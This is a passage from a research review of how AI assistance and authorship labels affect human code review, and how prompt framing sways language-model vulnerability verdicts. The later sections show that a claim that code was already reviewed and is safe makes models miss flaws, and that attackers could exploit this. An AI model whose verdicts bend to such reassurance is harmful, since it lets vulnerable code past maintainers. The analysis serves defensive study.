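Deciding between these explanations would require comparing results on only the planted issues that GPT-4 missed, but Tufano and colleagues report overall totals. Their data are public, so somebody could make the comparison, though 24 reviews per condition might be too few to settle much.

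The study's main evidence for a narrowed search is the number of distinct lines that developers commented on. Developers reviewing manually commented on 484 different lines in total, and those given a GPT-4 review commented on 371, or 23% fewer. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but developers without the AI review varied more in where they commented. On the Java number converter, for example, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three developers with the AI review raised three such issues.

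Some of this convergence is automatic, however, because everyone who reviewed a given program in the GPT-4 condition received the same AI review. If three people each keep most of the same nine comments, their comments will fall on the same lines, even if all three read the whole file carefully. The measure is based only on where people commented, so it can't show where they looked.

The perfect-review condition is a better test, and its results make a general loss of effort look less likely. Those developers kept the four planted issues and added 5.6 others on average. Developers in the manual condition reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, so they found a little under six others. If a ready-made review made people stop searching, the number of other issues should have dropped noticeably, but it hardly changed. This is a rough comparison of small groups, and a short review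 with four good comments may affect people differently from GPT-4's longer lists.

Other experiments show that reviewers' attention is easy to steer. Tufano and colleagues describe one by Fregnan and others, in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug when its file came early in the change. In another, by Spadini and others, existing review comments helped 85 participants find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. So a list of comments could well draw a reviewer towards some lines and away from others, and whether that is harmful depends on what the comments point to.

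The experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. In the paper's statistical model, the GPT-4 review barely changed the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double. If half of the developers would find an issue alone, anywhere from 33% to 66% could find it with the review. "No difference" here means that the experiment couldn't detect one, and Tufano and colleagues warn that it may have been too small.

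Even if the AI did lead developers to comment on the same lines, the harm would depend on how a project organises its reviews. There would be none in a project with one reviewer per pull request. But projects that assign two reviewers to each change do so because the second may see what the first missed, and that is less likely when both have read the same AI review.

### How far the result still holds

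AI reviewers have improved a lot since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers had confirmed and fixed. The test covered bugs in general rather than security flaws, and it measured the agents without a person. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. With a version from the same model family about five months older, the bug was named in 47.7% of cases.

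*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports a similar trend for security flaws, with overall detection and repair rates rising from about 50% in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% in September 2025.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI and people find partly different bugs. Their best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, and 64.2% of the bugs that came to light only afterwards. If AI and people found the same bugs, the agent would have missed nearly all of the later ones. A person who keeps the valid comments from an agent this good should therefore produce a clearly better review than she would have written alone. The perfect-review condition supports this, because developers almost never discarded a correct comment about a planted issue.

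Language models have already helped security experts find more flaws by means other than code review. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared penetration testers, who search for weaknesses by attacking a system, with and without access to a language model. The group with the model produced 173% more findings that expert judges accepted. The judges also had to examine 411 candidate findings from that group, compared with 139 from the group without the model.

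As AI reviewers improve, they miss fewer flaws, but maintainers also have less reason to search for the ones they miss. The equal medians in Tufano and colleagues' experiment came from a model that missed more than half of the planted issues, so we can't infer from them how carefully people would check code that a much better model had already reviewed.

### Time and confidence

Developers with an AI review took about 15 minutes longer on average than developers without one, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Tufano and colleagues attributed the extra time to reading the comments and checking them against the code. If so, the participants weren't simply accepting the AI's comments.

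A larger experiment at Meta supports this. In late 2024, the company showed randomly chosen reviewers patches that an AI had written in response to their comments. Those reviewers took longer, and *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) attributes the delay to their feeling responsible for checking the patches. The delay went away when the team collapsed the patches by default. The experiment again covered code in general, and it gave reviewers something concrete to check, which an AI review with no findings doesn't do.

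Developers' confidence barely varied between the conditions. Those who started from the perfect review usually ended up reporting all of the planted issues and rated their confidence at 3.8, while those who started from GPT-4's review typically reported half and rated theirs at 3.7. The developers evidently couldn't tell how much they had missed, so a maintainer's confidence in her review is a poor guide to whether the AI left something out.

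### False alarms and lost trust

Studies of security tools have looked mainly at what happens when the tool raises an alarm. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built a vulnerability detector into a code editor and watched 17 Microsoft developers use it on projects they knew, for about half an hour each. A small model scanned the code, then GPT-4 filtered the alerts and explained the rest. Participants looked for flaws in their own code rather than reviewing someone else's change, and more than half had experience building code-analysis tools.

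On a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, 80% of the detector's alerts were correct. On their own projects, the participating developers considered only 18% of the 51 alerts they commented on to be useful and free of significant problems. For another 51% of these alerts, the detector lacked context that the developer had. For example, it warned that an attacker might control a web address the program redirected users to, when the address came from an internal database. In the remaining 31%, it flagged a harmless pattern as dangerous.

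Just over half of the participants (53%) said they trusted the alerts, and 30% said frequent false alarms had made them lose trust in the tool. Some lost trust for more superficial reasons, including one developer who became suspicious because the coloured underlining started in the middle of a word. Even so, 59% would have kept using the tool. Developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) had a related worry, that false alarms from an AI reviewer would reduce trust and distract them from real problems.

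The same detector found only 32% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark and missed or misidentified the rest. None of the 17 developers could complain about the missed flaws, because there was no warning to dispute. People discover an AI reviewer's false alarms within minutes, but they may not learn about a missed flaw until months later, if somebody exploits it. Their trust will therefore depend much more on false alarms than on missed flaws. A vendor could gain trust by making its reviewer give fewer warnings, even if it then missed more flaws.

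Explanations may help people judge whether a warning is correct, but the evidence is weak. In one small experiment, six C and C++ programmers judged ten functions from the Linux kernel. A detector built on GPT-4 had labelled all ten as vulnerable, some of them wrongly. When the programmers saw only the label, 18 of their 30 judgements were correct (60%). When they also saw a description of a similar past vulnerability and its repair, 23 of 30 were correct (77%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The programmers always saw the detector's label, so the experiment can't show whether the label itself helped or harmed.

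*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which ten students judged whether each of six changes fixed a vulnerability. A classifier had already labeled all six as fixes, two of them wrongly. Students who also saw a generated explanation gave 23 correct answers out of 30, compared with 19 for the others. On the two mislabeled changes, where the explanation described a vulnerability that didn't exist, they took somewhat longer and did about as well as the others (six correct answers compared with five).

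### When the AI wrongly finds nothing

The case that matters most for security is an AI reviewer that reports no flaw in vulnerable code before a person reads it. As of December 2026, no known published experiment puts human code reviewers in this position and compares them with reviewers who have no AI. The crossed design from the previous section would allow that comparison. The 2023 experiment with students covered only positive predictions, and the paper notes that "the impacts of negatives remain unknown". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias in reviewers among the subjects that need controlled studies. Liu and Gao tested false reassurance on models, but not on human reviewers.

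In the study by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's review of the Python stopwatch program happened to list no issues, although the researchers had planted four. Only a few people can have received that review, since the study had 24 reviews spread over 12 programs, and the paper doesn't report their results separately.

False all-clears happen in practice. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) found that Copilot often missed known vulnerabilities and commented on minor issues instead. The product may have improved since, but even the best agent that Yang and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of the bugs.

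One company's working habits suggest how such a miss could get through. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology startup, describes an engineer who has an agent read a change, checks the agent's findings, and then decides whether to approve it. This careful routine caught at least one unreliable test that had passed the automated checks by luck. But if the agent reports no findings, the engineer has nothing to check unless they also read the code independently.

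The closest experiment on people concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises the study, in which Serafini and others gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, the same weak algorithm that Braz and colleagues planted. Participants relied too heavily on ChatGPT, and neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame this. But they were asking for help with a task they had to finish, whereas a reviewer's job is to find fault. They could also have looked up whether MD5 was safe, while a reviewer who is told only that the code has no problems has no specific claim to look up.

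Braz and colleagues' figures suggest how large the effect could be. If an all-clear led reviewers asked to look for security flaws to behave like those given no instructions, detection would fall from 54% to 12%. That would be a severe case, since it assumes that the AI's message completely cancels the effect of the request. Reviewers might instead treat the message as one more bot comment and search as before. Some independent checking is plausible, given the extra time Tufano and colleagues' participants spent and the Microsoft developers' scepticism, but both groups had comments or alerts to check.

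An experiment to test this would need more people than most of the experiments above. Suppose an all-clear from the AI reduced detection from 54% to 34%. If each person reviewed one change with one flaw, the experiment would need about 95 people with the all-clear and 95 without AI for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Braz and colleagues got 150 usable participants from the 522 people who opened their experiment. At that rate, researchers would have to attract more than 600 people, and more still if they added groups for clean code or correct AI verdicts.

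## How knowing that a machine or a person wrote a patch changes the review

Practitioners say they review code more strictly when they believe an AI wrote it, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply trusted machines too much. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests in general, and 64.9% said they start with less trust in AI-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

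People don't always review code the way they say they do, so experiments give better evidence than their own accounts. Researchers show reviewers the same code and vary only the description of its author. The experiments below all tested people, though author names also affect language models.

### Two AI-written patches, one credited to a person

The most direct test used patches for security vulnerabilities. Iannone and colleagues recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals. After they excluded people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, 79 students and all 14 professionals remained. The four vulnerabilities came from open-source Java projects. One let a crafted ZIP archive write files outside the intended folder, two let a crafted image send the program into an endless loop, and one let a crafted XML document load sensitive files.

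For each vulnerability, participants chose between a patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then chose again after being falsely told that a person had written one of them. Each participant was told in two of the four rounds that the patch they had picked came from a person, and in the other two that it came from an AI.

| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Kept it | Switched | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
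|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 174 of 186 | 12 (6.5%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| An AI | 154 of 186 | 32 (17.2%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

The odds that participants switched away from their chosen patch were 3.01 times as high when it was labeled as AI-written, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). But they still kept 83% of the patches they believed an AI had written, and the label changed roughly one decision in nine.

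The professionals switched equally often under either label. With only 28 professional decisions per label, this is weak evidence that experience protects against the bias. A rough 95% interval for the difference extends about 16 percentage points either side of zero, so it includes the 13-point difference found among students.

The gap could come from distrust of AI, from trust in people, or from both, because the experiment had no round in which participants chose again without learning anything about the patches' authors. The written explanations suggest that trust in people played the larger part, since 21 expressed trust in human authors and only six expressed distrust of AI. Some participants argued that a human developer would know the system better.

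Switching also did no harm, because both patches in each pair passed the tests and the researchers had checked by hand that both removed the vulnerability. A reviewer who sees little difference between two patches can reasonably choose based on who or what wrote them, especially if she isn't sure she has understood the code. The results therefore concern preferences between good patches and don't show whether an AI label makes people better or worse at spotting a bad one.

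In 271 of the 372 explanations for their final choices (73%), participants didn't comment on who had written the patches. Among professionals, the share was 79%. This suggests that participants usually ignored the label, but 25 of the 44 switches came with explanations of this kind. Some of those participants probably just changed their minds on a second look, while others may have reacted to the label without saying so or without noticing. In 36 answers, participants said the label made no difference, which is consistent with their choices, since none of these answers accompanied a switch.

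Of the 93 participants, 76 said that the comments in the patches had also influenced their decisions. This could favour AI-written patches, because language models write comments fluently. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which collects what practitioners have written about code review, reports a recurring complaint that AI code is harder to review because it looks clean and idiomatic.

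### Patches credited to a security tool

A different label made people more favourable to a machine's work. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) gave 72 master's students patches for seven vulnerabilities in Java projects. The patches came from automated program repair tools, which are older than today's AI coding assistants. Six were general bug-repair tools, and one, SeqTrans, specialised in security.

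Every patch passed the available tests, but many were bad. Experts had classified a patch as partially correct if it removed the vulnerability but might break something else, and as wrong if it was clearly faulty despite passing the tests. The students classified each patch themselves and chose one per vulnerability to adopt. Adding up the counts in the paper gives these results:

| What the patch really was | Students called it wrong | Partially correct | Correct |
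|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

According to one chart in the paper, students recognised 43% of the wrong patches, but the counts for individual patches give 67%, which is more consistent with the paper's other percentages.

Students labelled 67% of wrong patches correctly and only 22% of correct ones. Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify and that code review is an effective filter. But the students also called 56% of the correct patches wrong. Treating "wrong" as a flag gives a *d′* of about 0.29, so a student shown one wrong and one correct patch would pick out the wrong one only 58% of the time. The students were mostly quick to reject patches, though they weren't guessing entirely, because they were more likely to label a patch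 correct if it was correct than if it was partially correct. Most had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, so security engineers would presumably do better.

In the second phase, the researchers labelled some patches as coming from a security tool and let the students revise their choices. One group saw this label on the patches from SeqTrans, which was accurate, while the other saw it falsely applied to patches from one of the general tools. Students in both groups moved towards the labelled patches, whether or not those patches were correct. The comparison between the true and false labels was inconclusive.

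Even the true label was a poor guide, because SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Among students given the true label, the paper reports 17 switches from a correct patch to a wrong one and 36 from one wrong patch to another. The 17 are more informative. For two of the vulnerabilities every available patch was wrong, so a student who switched there had no correct patch to choose.

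Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to believe a source because of its supposed expertise. They argue that the switches weren't ordinary second thoughts because so many failed to improve the choice. That argument is weak because the students could barely tell good patches from bad, so ordinary second thoughts would often have failed too. The direction of the switches is better evidence of authority bias. SeqTrans was already the most popular source before the students knew anything about it, with 185 of 511 adoptions. Its share then rose, whereas random switching should have lowered it.

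Following the label was also understandable. A student who can't judge the code has little else to go on, and a tool built for security sounds more likely to be right than one that isn't. The students' mistake was to assume that the specialised tool worked well, which they had no way to check.

These results are consistent with those of Iannone and colleagues if people care more about how competent a source sounds relative to the alternative than about whether it is a machine. A human developer sounds more competent than an unnamed AI, and a security tool sounds more competent than a general one. People may also differ in what they initially assume about machines. Papotti and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan and others in which inexperienced developers trusted automated repairs more than human ones. The students in the 2026 experiment tended to trust humans more.

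### Longer looks at AI-labelled code

Choices between patches don't reveal how people read them. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, a study of general code review rather than security review, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but in two of each participant's files, the researchers marked one or two fragments as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented AI tool. Other participants saw the same fragments without the mark.

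The eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than a fifth of a second, and saccades, the jumps between them. Khojah and colleagues used total fixation time to measure how long people examined a fragment. They took short saccades as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, and long ones as a sign of skimming.

Participants fixated longer on code with the AI label, and the difference grew with the complexity of the code. The label made almost no difference on the simplest fragments. It added about 5 seconds on a six-line fragment that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line fragment. Saccades were about the same length with or without the label, so the researchers concluded that reviewers spent more time on the code but were no more thorough.

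That depends on whether saccade length is a good measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who stares at a condition for an extra 5 seconds to work out when it could fail is being more thorough, even if her eyes jump as far as before. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

The extra time may come from the information in the label rather than from distrust. The label included highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. A human author's note about what the code should do might have slowed them down just as much.

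In interviews, 20 participants said the label hadn't changed what they looked for. The other 12 adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Concentrating on style is more dangerous for security, because a missing length check is a logic fault that can occur in tidy code. One test manager who concentrated on style trusted AI code more than human code but still looked at the labelled fragments for longer, so viewing time is a poor measure of trust.

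### Whether the label changes decisions

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, an experiment on code in general. They asked 385 participants to review a change and accept or reject a suggested revision to it. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label named a person or an AI as the source.

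Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically detectable effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. But if half of the participants saw each label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in acceptance rates of less than about 14 percentage points. The gap between the two labels was 11 points in the experiment on security patches, although that experiment measured switching between patches rather than accepting a revision.

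Older experiments don't agree with each other either. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and others in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the requests were labelled as a machine's work. The machine was an automated repair tool from before language models. In another experiment, Tang and others had 28 participants check and repair short pieces of AI-written code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), those who knew where the code came from searched and verified more, and their mental workload rose.

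The way the experiments presented the label may explain some of the disagreement. Iannone and colleagues announced the supposed authors on a separate page and immediately asked participants to reconsider. This draws attention to authorship and may lead participants to think it should matter. In ordinary review, the label is one detail among many, and the reviewer has a specific patch to accept or reject. I expect the effect there to be closer to the null result, at least on the final decision.

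### Wary of the author, deferential to the reviewer

People can distrust code written by an AI and still rely on an AI's review of code. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments. Somebody has to examine a change written by an AI anyway, so distrust leads naturally to a closer look. An AI's review supplies an examination that somebody would otherwise have to do, so distrusting it means doing that work again, which takes a maintainer far more effort than switching between two patches on a questionnaire. A maintainer could therefore distrust AI equally as an author and as a reviewer, but act on that distrust only when it is the author.

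A product's name may also affect how much a maintainer trusts it. When a vendor sells an AI reviewer as a security specialist, the label is much the same as the one that influenced Papotti and colleagues' students. A maintainer might then check a patch from a general-purpose AI carefully but accept a security verdict from a product built on the same model. This is a guess, since those students were choosing repairs and not reading verdicts.

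Distrust of an AI author could increase reliance on an AI reviewer. Suppose the contributor who deleted the length check from `read_name` had said that an AI agent wrote the change. The maintainer wants more evidence than usual before she merges it, as 61.1% of the practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they would for AI-written changes. If the AI reviewer then reports no security problems, she may count that as the extra evidence, even if the agent and the reviewer are versions of the same model and miss the same kinds of problems.

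The survey also contains evidence against this. When asked what would be enough to approve an AI-written change, 55.2% of respondents chose their own reasoning through the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for a human-written change. Reviewers who work that way in practice wouldn't settle for an AI's verdict. But several of the eye-tracking participants also said they reviewed AI code more thoroughly, and their saccades didn't show it.

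None of these experiments varied both the supposed author and the supposed reviewer. Researchers could do so by showing people the same vulnerable change and the same review wrongly calling it safe, with each labeled as the work of a human or an AI. If wariness of the author carries over to the review, people should catch the flaw most often when both are labeled as AI work. If people treat the review as a substitute for their own checking, labeling the change as AI-written should make little difference once they have the review.

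### Security decisions

For a security decision, it matters whether a label makes people accept vulnerable code. Papotti and colleagues came closest to measuring this, because their students could adopt security patches that didn't work, and the security label led some of them to do so. But the students knew that a vulnerability existed, and their code editor highlighted the faulty line, whereas a maintainer reading an ordinary pull request has no such warning. Iannone and colleagues also used real vulnerabilities, but none of their participants' choices could have left one open.

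The eye-tracking study and the experiment on complexity resemble ordinary review more closely but didn't measure security. The finding about complexity probably applies to security review too, since code that parses files or checks permissions is often hard to follow, and nothing suggests that people are better at rejecting bad suggestions when the flaw affects security. The finding is weaker evidence about short changes like the one to `read_name`, where the difficulty lies in code outside the diff.

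An AI label is also weak protection against an attacker, because the author usually decides whether to disclose that an AI wrote the code. Honest contributors who disclose it get a more sceptical review, and an attacker can try to avoid this by claiming to have written the code by hand. The claim may even make reviewers more willing to accept strange code. A game developer in the study by Khojah and colleagues said that oddly complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looks strange.

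## How AI reviewers' verdicts follow what they are told about the code

In the framing experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, six language models judged whether files contained security flaws. The models read whole files rather than pull requests, and the claim about the code came from the user who asked for the review. The experiment had no human reviewers.

### The files and the five prompts

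The CrossVul collection contains 13,738 pairs of vulnerable and repaired files. The researchers discarded repairs that changed more than one file, and files longer than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). From the remaining 3,968 pairs, they drew 50 at random for each of five groups: SQL injection in PHP, out-of-bounds reads in C, out-of-bounds writes in C, and cross-site scripting in PHP and in JavaScript. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Three of the vulnerable files contained only the text "404: Not Found", which left 247 vulnerable and 250 repaired files.

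The five prompts made different claims about the file. For a file from the SQL injection group, they ran roughly as follows:

| Prompt | Claim about the file | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Review it for potential vulnerabilities |
| Mild suspicion | The user thinks there might be a security issue | Check it |
| Firm suspicion | It has an SQL injection vulnerability | Identify where |
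| Mild reassurance | The user believes it is secure | Verify |
| Firm reassurance | Somebody has reviewed it, and it is free of SQL injection | Please confirm |

Every model had to answer yes or no and support a yes with a line number, the faulty code and an explanation. Six models, five prompts and 497 files make 14,910 queries, so each combination ran once. The models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness, so a single changed verdict may be chance. For example, DeepSeek V3 detected the missing input sanitization behind CVE-2012-0976 under the neutral prompt and missed it under a reassuring prompt, but it might also have missed it on a second neutral run. Rates across about 250 files are much less affected by this randomness.

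The prompts differ in more than their claims, which makes the results harder to interpret. The neutral prompt asks about vulnerabilities of any kind, but the firm reassurance asks the model to confirm that one kind, SQL injection, is absent. An answer of "no" may therefore mean only that the model found no SQL injection, even if it detected something else. The firm reassurance also asks the model to confirm a conclusion rather than review the code, and that change may affect the answer as much as the claim does.

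### Detection and false alarms in six models

Firm reassurance lowered both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in every model:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: firm reassurance | Repaired files flagged: neutral | Repaired files flagged: firm reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
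| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model whose fall in detection was not statistically significant. But its false alarms fell significantly, by 16.8 points, so the claim did affect its verdicts.

Mild reassurance, in which the user said they believed the code was secure, had much less effect on most models than the firm prompt, which reported a completed review. It cut detection by 23.1 points in GPT-4o-mini and 53.8 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by less than two points in each of the other four. The experiment can't show which part of the firm prompt made the difference, because that prompt was also more confident, named the flaw and asked for confirmation.

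Newer models were not consistently harder to sway. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell by 21.9 points, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 16.2. But Sonnet's rate of correct findings, calculated earlier from its stated reasons, did not fall, so ranking the models by lost detections would overstate how much Sonnet was swayed.

All six models classified more files correctly overall after the firm reassurance than under the neutral prompt. Sonnet's accuracy rose from about 51% to 60% and Opus's from about 54% to 59%. Accuracy rose because the reassurance was true of the repaired files, which made up half the set, and the models had been flagging nearly all of those. After the reassurance, the models raised fewer false alarms on repaired files but also missed more flaws in vulnerable ones. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to these two changes, but a project worried about attackers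 would not.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the mild hint of a bug

Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged *fewer* files when the user suspected a security issue than when the user expressed no opinion:

| Prompt | Vulnerable files flagged | Repaired files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Firm suspicion | 83.4% | 82.0% |
| Neutral | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Mild suspicion | 43.7% | 43.2% |
| Mild reassurance | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Firm reassurance | 8.5% | 5.2% |

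The four prompts other than the neutral one are in the expected order, so the neutral prompt may be the exception, and the results don't necessarily show that a hint of a bug backfires with this model. The neutral prompt asks for "potential" vulnerabilities, which encourages a model to report anything that could conceivably go wrong. The mildly suspicious prompt asks the model to check whether an issue exists, which may set a higher bar.

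If the neutral prompt itself encourages flags, the problem extends beyond Haiku. The experiment measures every effect against that prompt, so reassurance would look stronger and suspicion weaker than they are. The other models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files under the neutral prompt, which left little room for the same quirk to show in their results.

The two columns are also nearly identical. Haiku's verdict depended heavily on the prompt and hardly at all on whether the file contained the repair. Its results are good evidence that wording changes verdicts, but they provide little evidence about whether reassurance makes a model worse at reading code, because Haiku barely distinguished repaired files from unrepaired ones under any prompt.

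### Flags for the wrong reason

The researchers' manual check of the models' explanations shows that the high detection rates greatly overstate how often the models identified the known flaw. Under the neutral prompt, the share of detections for which the model gave a wrong reason ranged from 46% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus therefore identified the known flaw in at most 52% of the vulnerable files, and Haiku in at most 20%. The true figures may be lower because some explanations were too generic to count as right or wrong.

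These limits also cap the harm that reassurance can have done. Haiku's detection rate fell by 59.9 points, but its rate of correct findings can't have fallen by more than about 20 points, because it was no higher than about 20% to begin with. At least two-thirds of the fall therefore came from losing flags that had never identified the known flaw.

A reviewer that gives the wrong reason for flagging a file may still have found a real problem, because long files from real projects often contain several bugs, and 39% of these files had more than 1,000 lines. About a quarter of the 240 flags sampled from the repaired code pointed to real bugs.

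Opus accounts for much of that quarter. Of its 40 sampled flags, 57.5% identified real bugs, compared with 18% for the other five models together. If the sample is representative, Opus raised false alarms on about 37% of the repaired files, not 88%. Some of the reasons it gave on vulnerable files that were counted as wrong probably described real bugs too. Opus is therefore a better reviewer than its row in the table suggests, and when reassurance stopped it from flagging a repaired file, the lost flag would often have identified a real bug.

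The alarms that really were false followed recognisable patterns. In the study's first version, which sampled 160 flags from the four older models, some false alarms about memory arose merely because the code contained a risky function such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, flagged a repaired file despite the project's bounds-checking macro. In 28% to 30% of the cases involving injection flaws, the models assumed that every variable holds input from an attacker. DeepSeek V3 flagged one file whose code already cleaned the input. The models also overlooked protections such as parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from database commands.

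Patterns like these help explain why repairing a few lines so rarely changed the verdict. A model that reacts to `strcpy` will flag the file both before and after somebody adds a length check. The presence of `strcpy` is weak evidence of a vulnerability, so it isn't surprising that the model drops its flag when told confidently that the code is safe.

### Whether missed flaws rose more than false alarms

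The data only weakly support the researchers' claim, in the first version of the study, that the effect was strongly asymmetric, with missed flaws increasing sharply and false alarms changing little. The claim matters because it implies that framing a change as safe sways a reviewer's verdict much more than framing it as dangerous.

The comparison pairs the effect of reassurance on vulnerable files with the effect of suspicion on repaired ones, where the ceiling already noted for GPT-4o-mini limited most of the other models too:

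| Model | Room for false alarms to rise (points) | Change with firm suspicion (points) | Change with firm reassurance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | +0.8 | −94.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.6 | +13.6 | −63.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.8 | +2.4 | −46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.3 | −5.3 | −40.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.2 | +3.2 | −26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | +4.1 | −16.8 |

The researchers acknowledged the problem themselves, noting that most models' false-alarm rates were already very high.

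The asymmetry sometimes reverses when each change is measured against the largest change possible. Firm suspicion produced 34% of the possible increase in Opus's detections, while firm reassurance removed only 7% of its existing detections. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures are 44% and 17%. These percentages don't prove that suspicion is the stronger influence, because they rest on very few files (about ten for Opus and eight for Gemini), and verdicts on those files may be unusually hard or easy to change. But they do show that the raw changes can't establish that reassurance is stronger.

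The last column more directly contradicts the claim that false alarms change little. Firm reassurance reduced false alarms in all six models, and by more percentage points than it reduced detections. The models became less likely to flag any code, vulnerable or not, as the signal-detection analysis of GPT-4o-mini also showed. Prompts can lower the false-alarm rate a lot, even though they raise it only a little when it starts at 95%.

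The weaker claim that reassurance moves models further than suspicion does may still be true. Haiku was the only model whose false alarm rate had plenty of room to move in both directions. Firm suspicion raised that rate by 13.6 of a possible 31.6 points, and firm reassurance lowered it by 63.2 of a possible 68.4. The doubt about the neutral prompt applies here too, but it can't easily explain the whole gap.

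Shahriar and colleagues found something similar in June 2026 with a different framing. Models looking for security flaws detected fewer of them when prompts stressed the benefit of letting code through, but stressing the harm of a breach changed little. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models asked to look for vulnerabilities already take breaches into account, so a reminder adds nothing, whereas the benefit of letting code through is a new consideration.

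The surviving version is the important one for security, because an attacker would also use reassurance. Defenders need to know that reassurance reduces false alarms as well as increasing misses. A maintainer who sees fewer false alarms could easily think the AI reviewer has improved.

### Why the remaining flags look better

Models that were falsely reassured about the code flagged fewer vulnerable files, but they were more often right about the reason when they flagged one. GPT-4o-mini was the extreme case: it correctly explained eight of its nine detections. Surprisingly, the false reassurance seems to have made the model's findings more precise.

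One explanation is that the model dropped its weakest guesses first. To flag a file after being told that a reviewer has cleared it, a model has to contradict the user, and it may do so only when the evidence is plain. This stricter threshold improves the average quality of the flags even if the model reads code no better than before.

Another explanation is that the firm reassurance contains a hint. It names a type of flaw, and in a vulnerable file that is the type present. A model asked to confirm that a PHP file is free of SQL injection will look for SQL injection, and if it reports a flaw, it will probably report that one, whereas under the neutral prompt it could report any type of flaw.

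The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under firm suspicion fits this second explanation. That prompt also names the flaw, and Sonnet flagged slightly fewer repaired files with it than with the neutral prompt, as if it had looked for the named flaw and sometimes reported not finding it. The difference was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant. A much better test would be to ask the model to check for SQL injection without saying whether the file contains any. If precision rose just as much under that prompt, the hint would explain the paradox, and detection would have fallen partly because the question was narrower.

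GPT-4o-mini reported the known flaw in only eight of 247 files, even though the reassuring prompt specified exactly what to look for. Its nine flags are also too few for a good estimate of precision, since the 95% interval for eight correct flags out of nine is about 52% to nearly 100%.

A high share of correct comments is a poor sign of safety for the same reason. A maintainer using a model in this state would receive few comments, nearly all of them worth reading, and would have no direct way to notice the 239 flaws it missed.

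### Injection flaws and memory flaws

The study's first version also concluded that the effect depends on the type of flaw. Detection of memory flaws worsened most in cases that depended on a subtle check, and models missed injection flaws because they misread how data flowed through the program.

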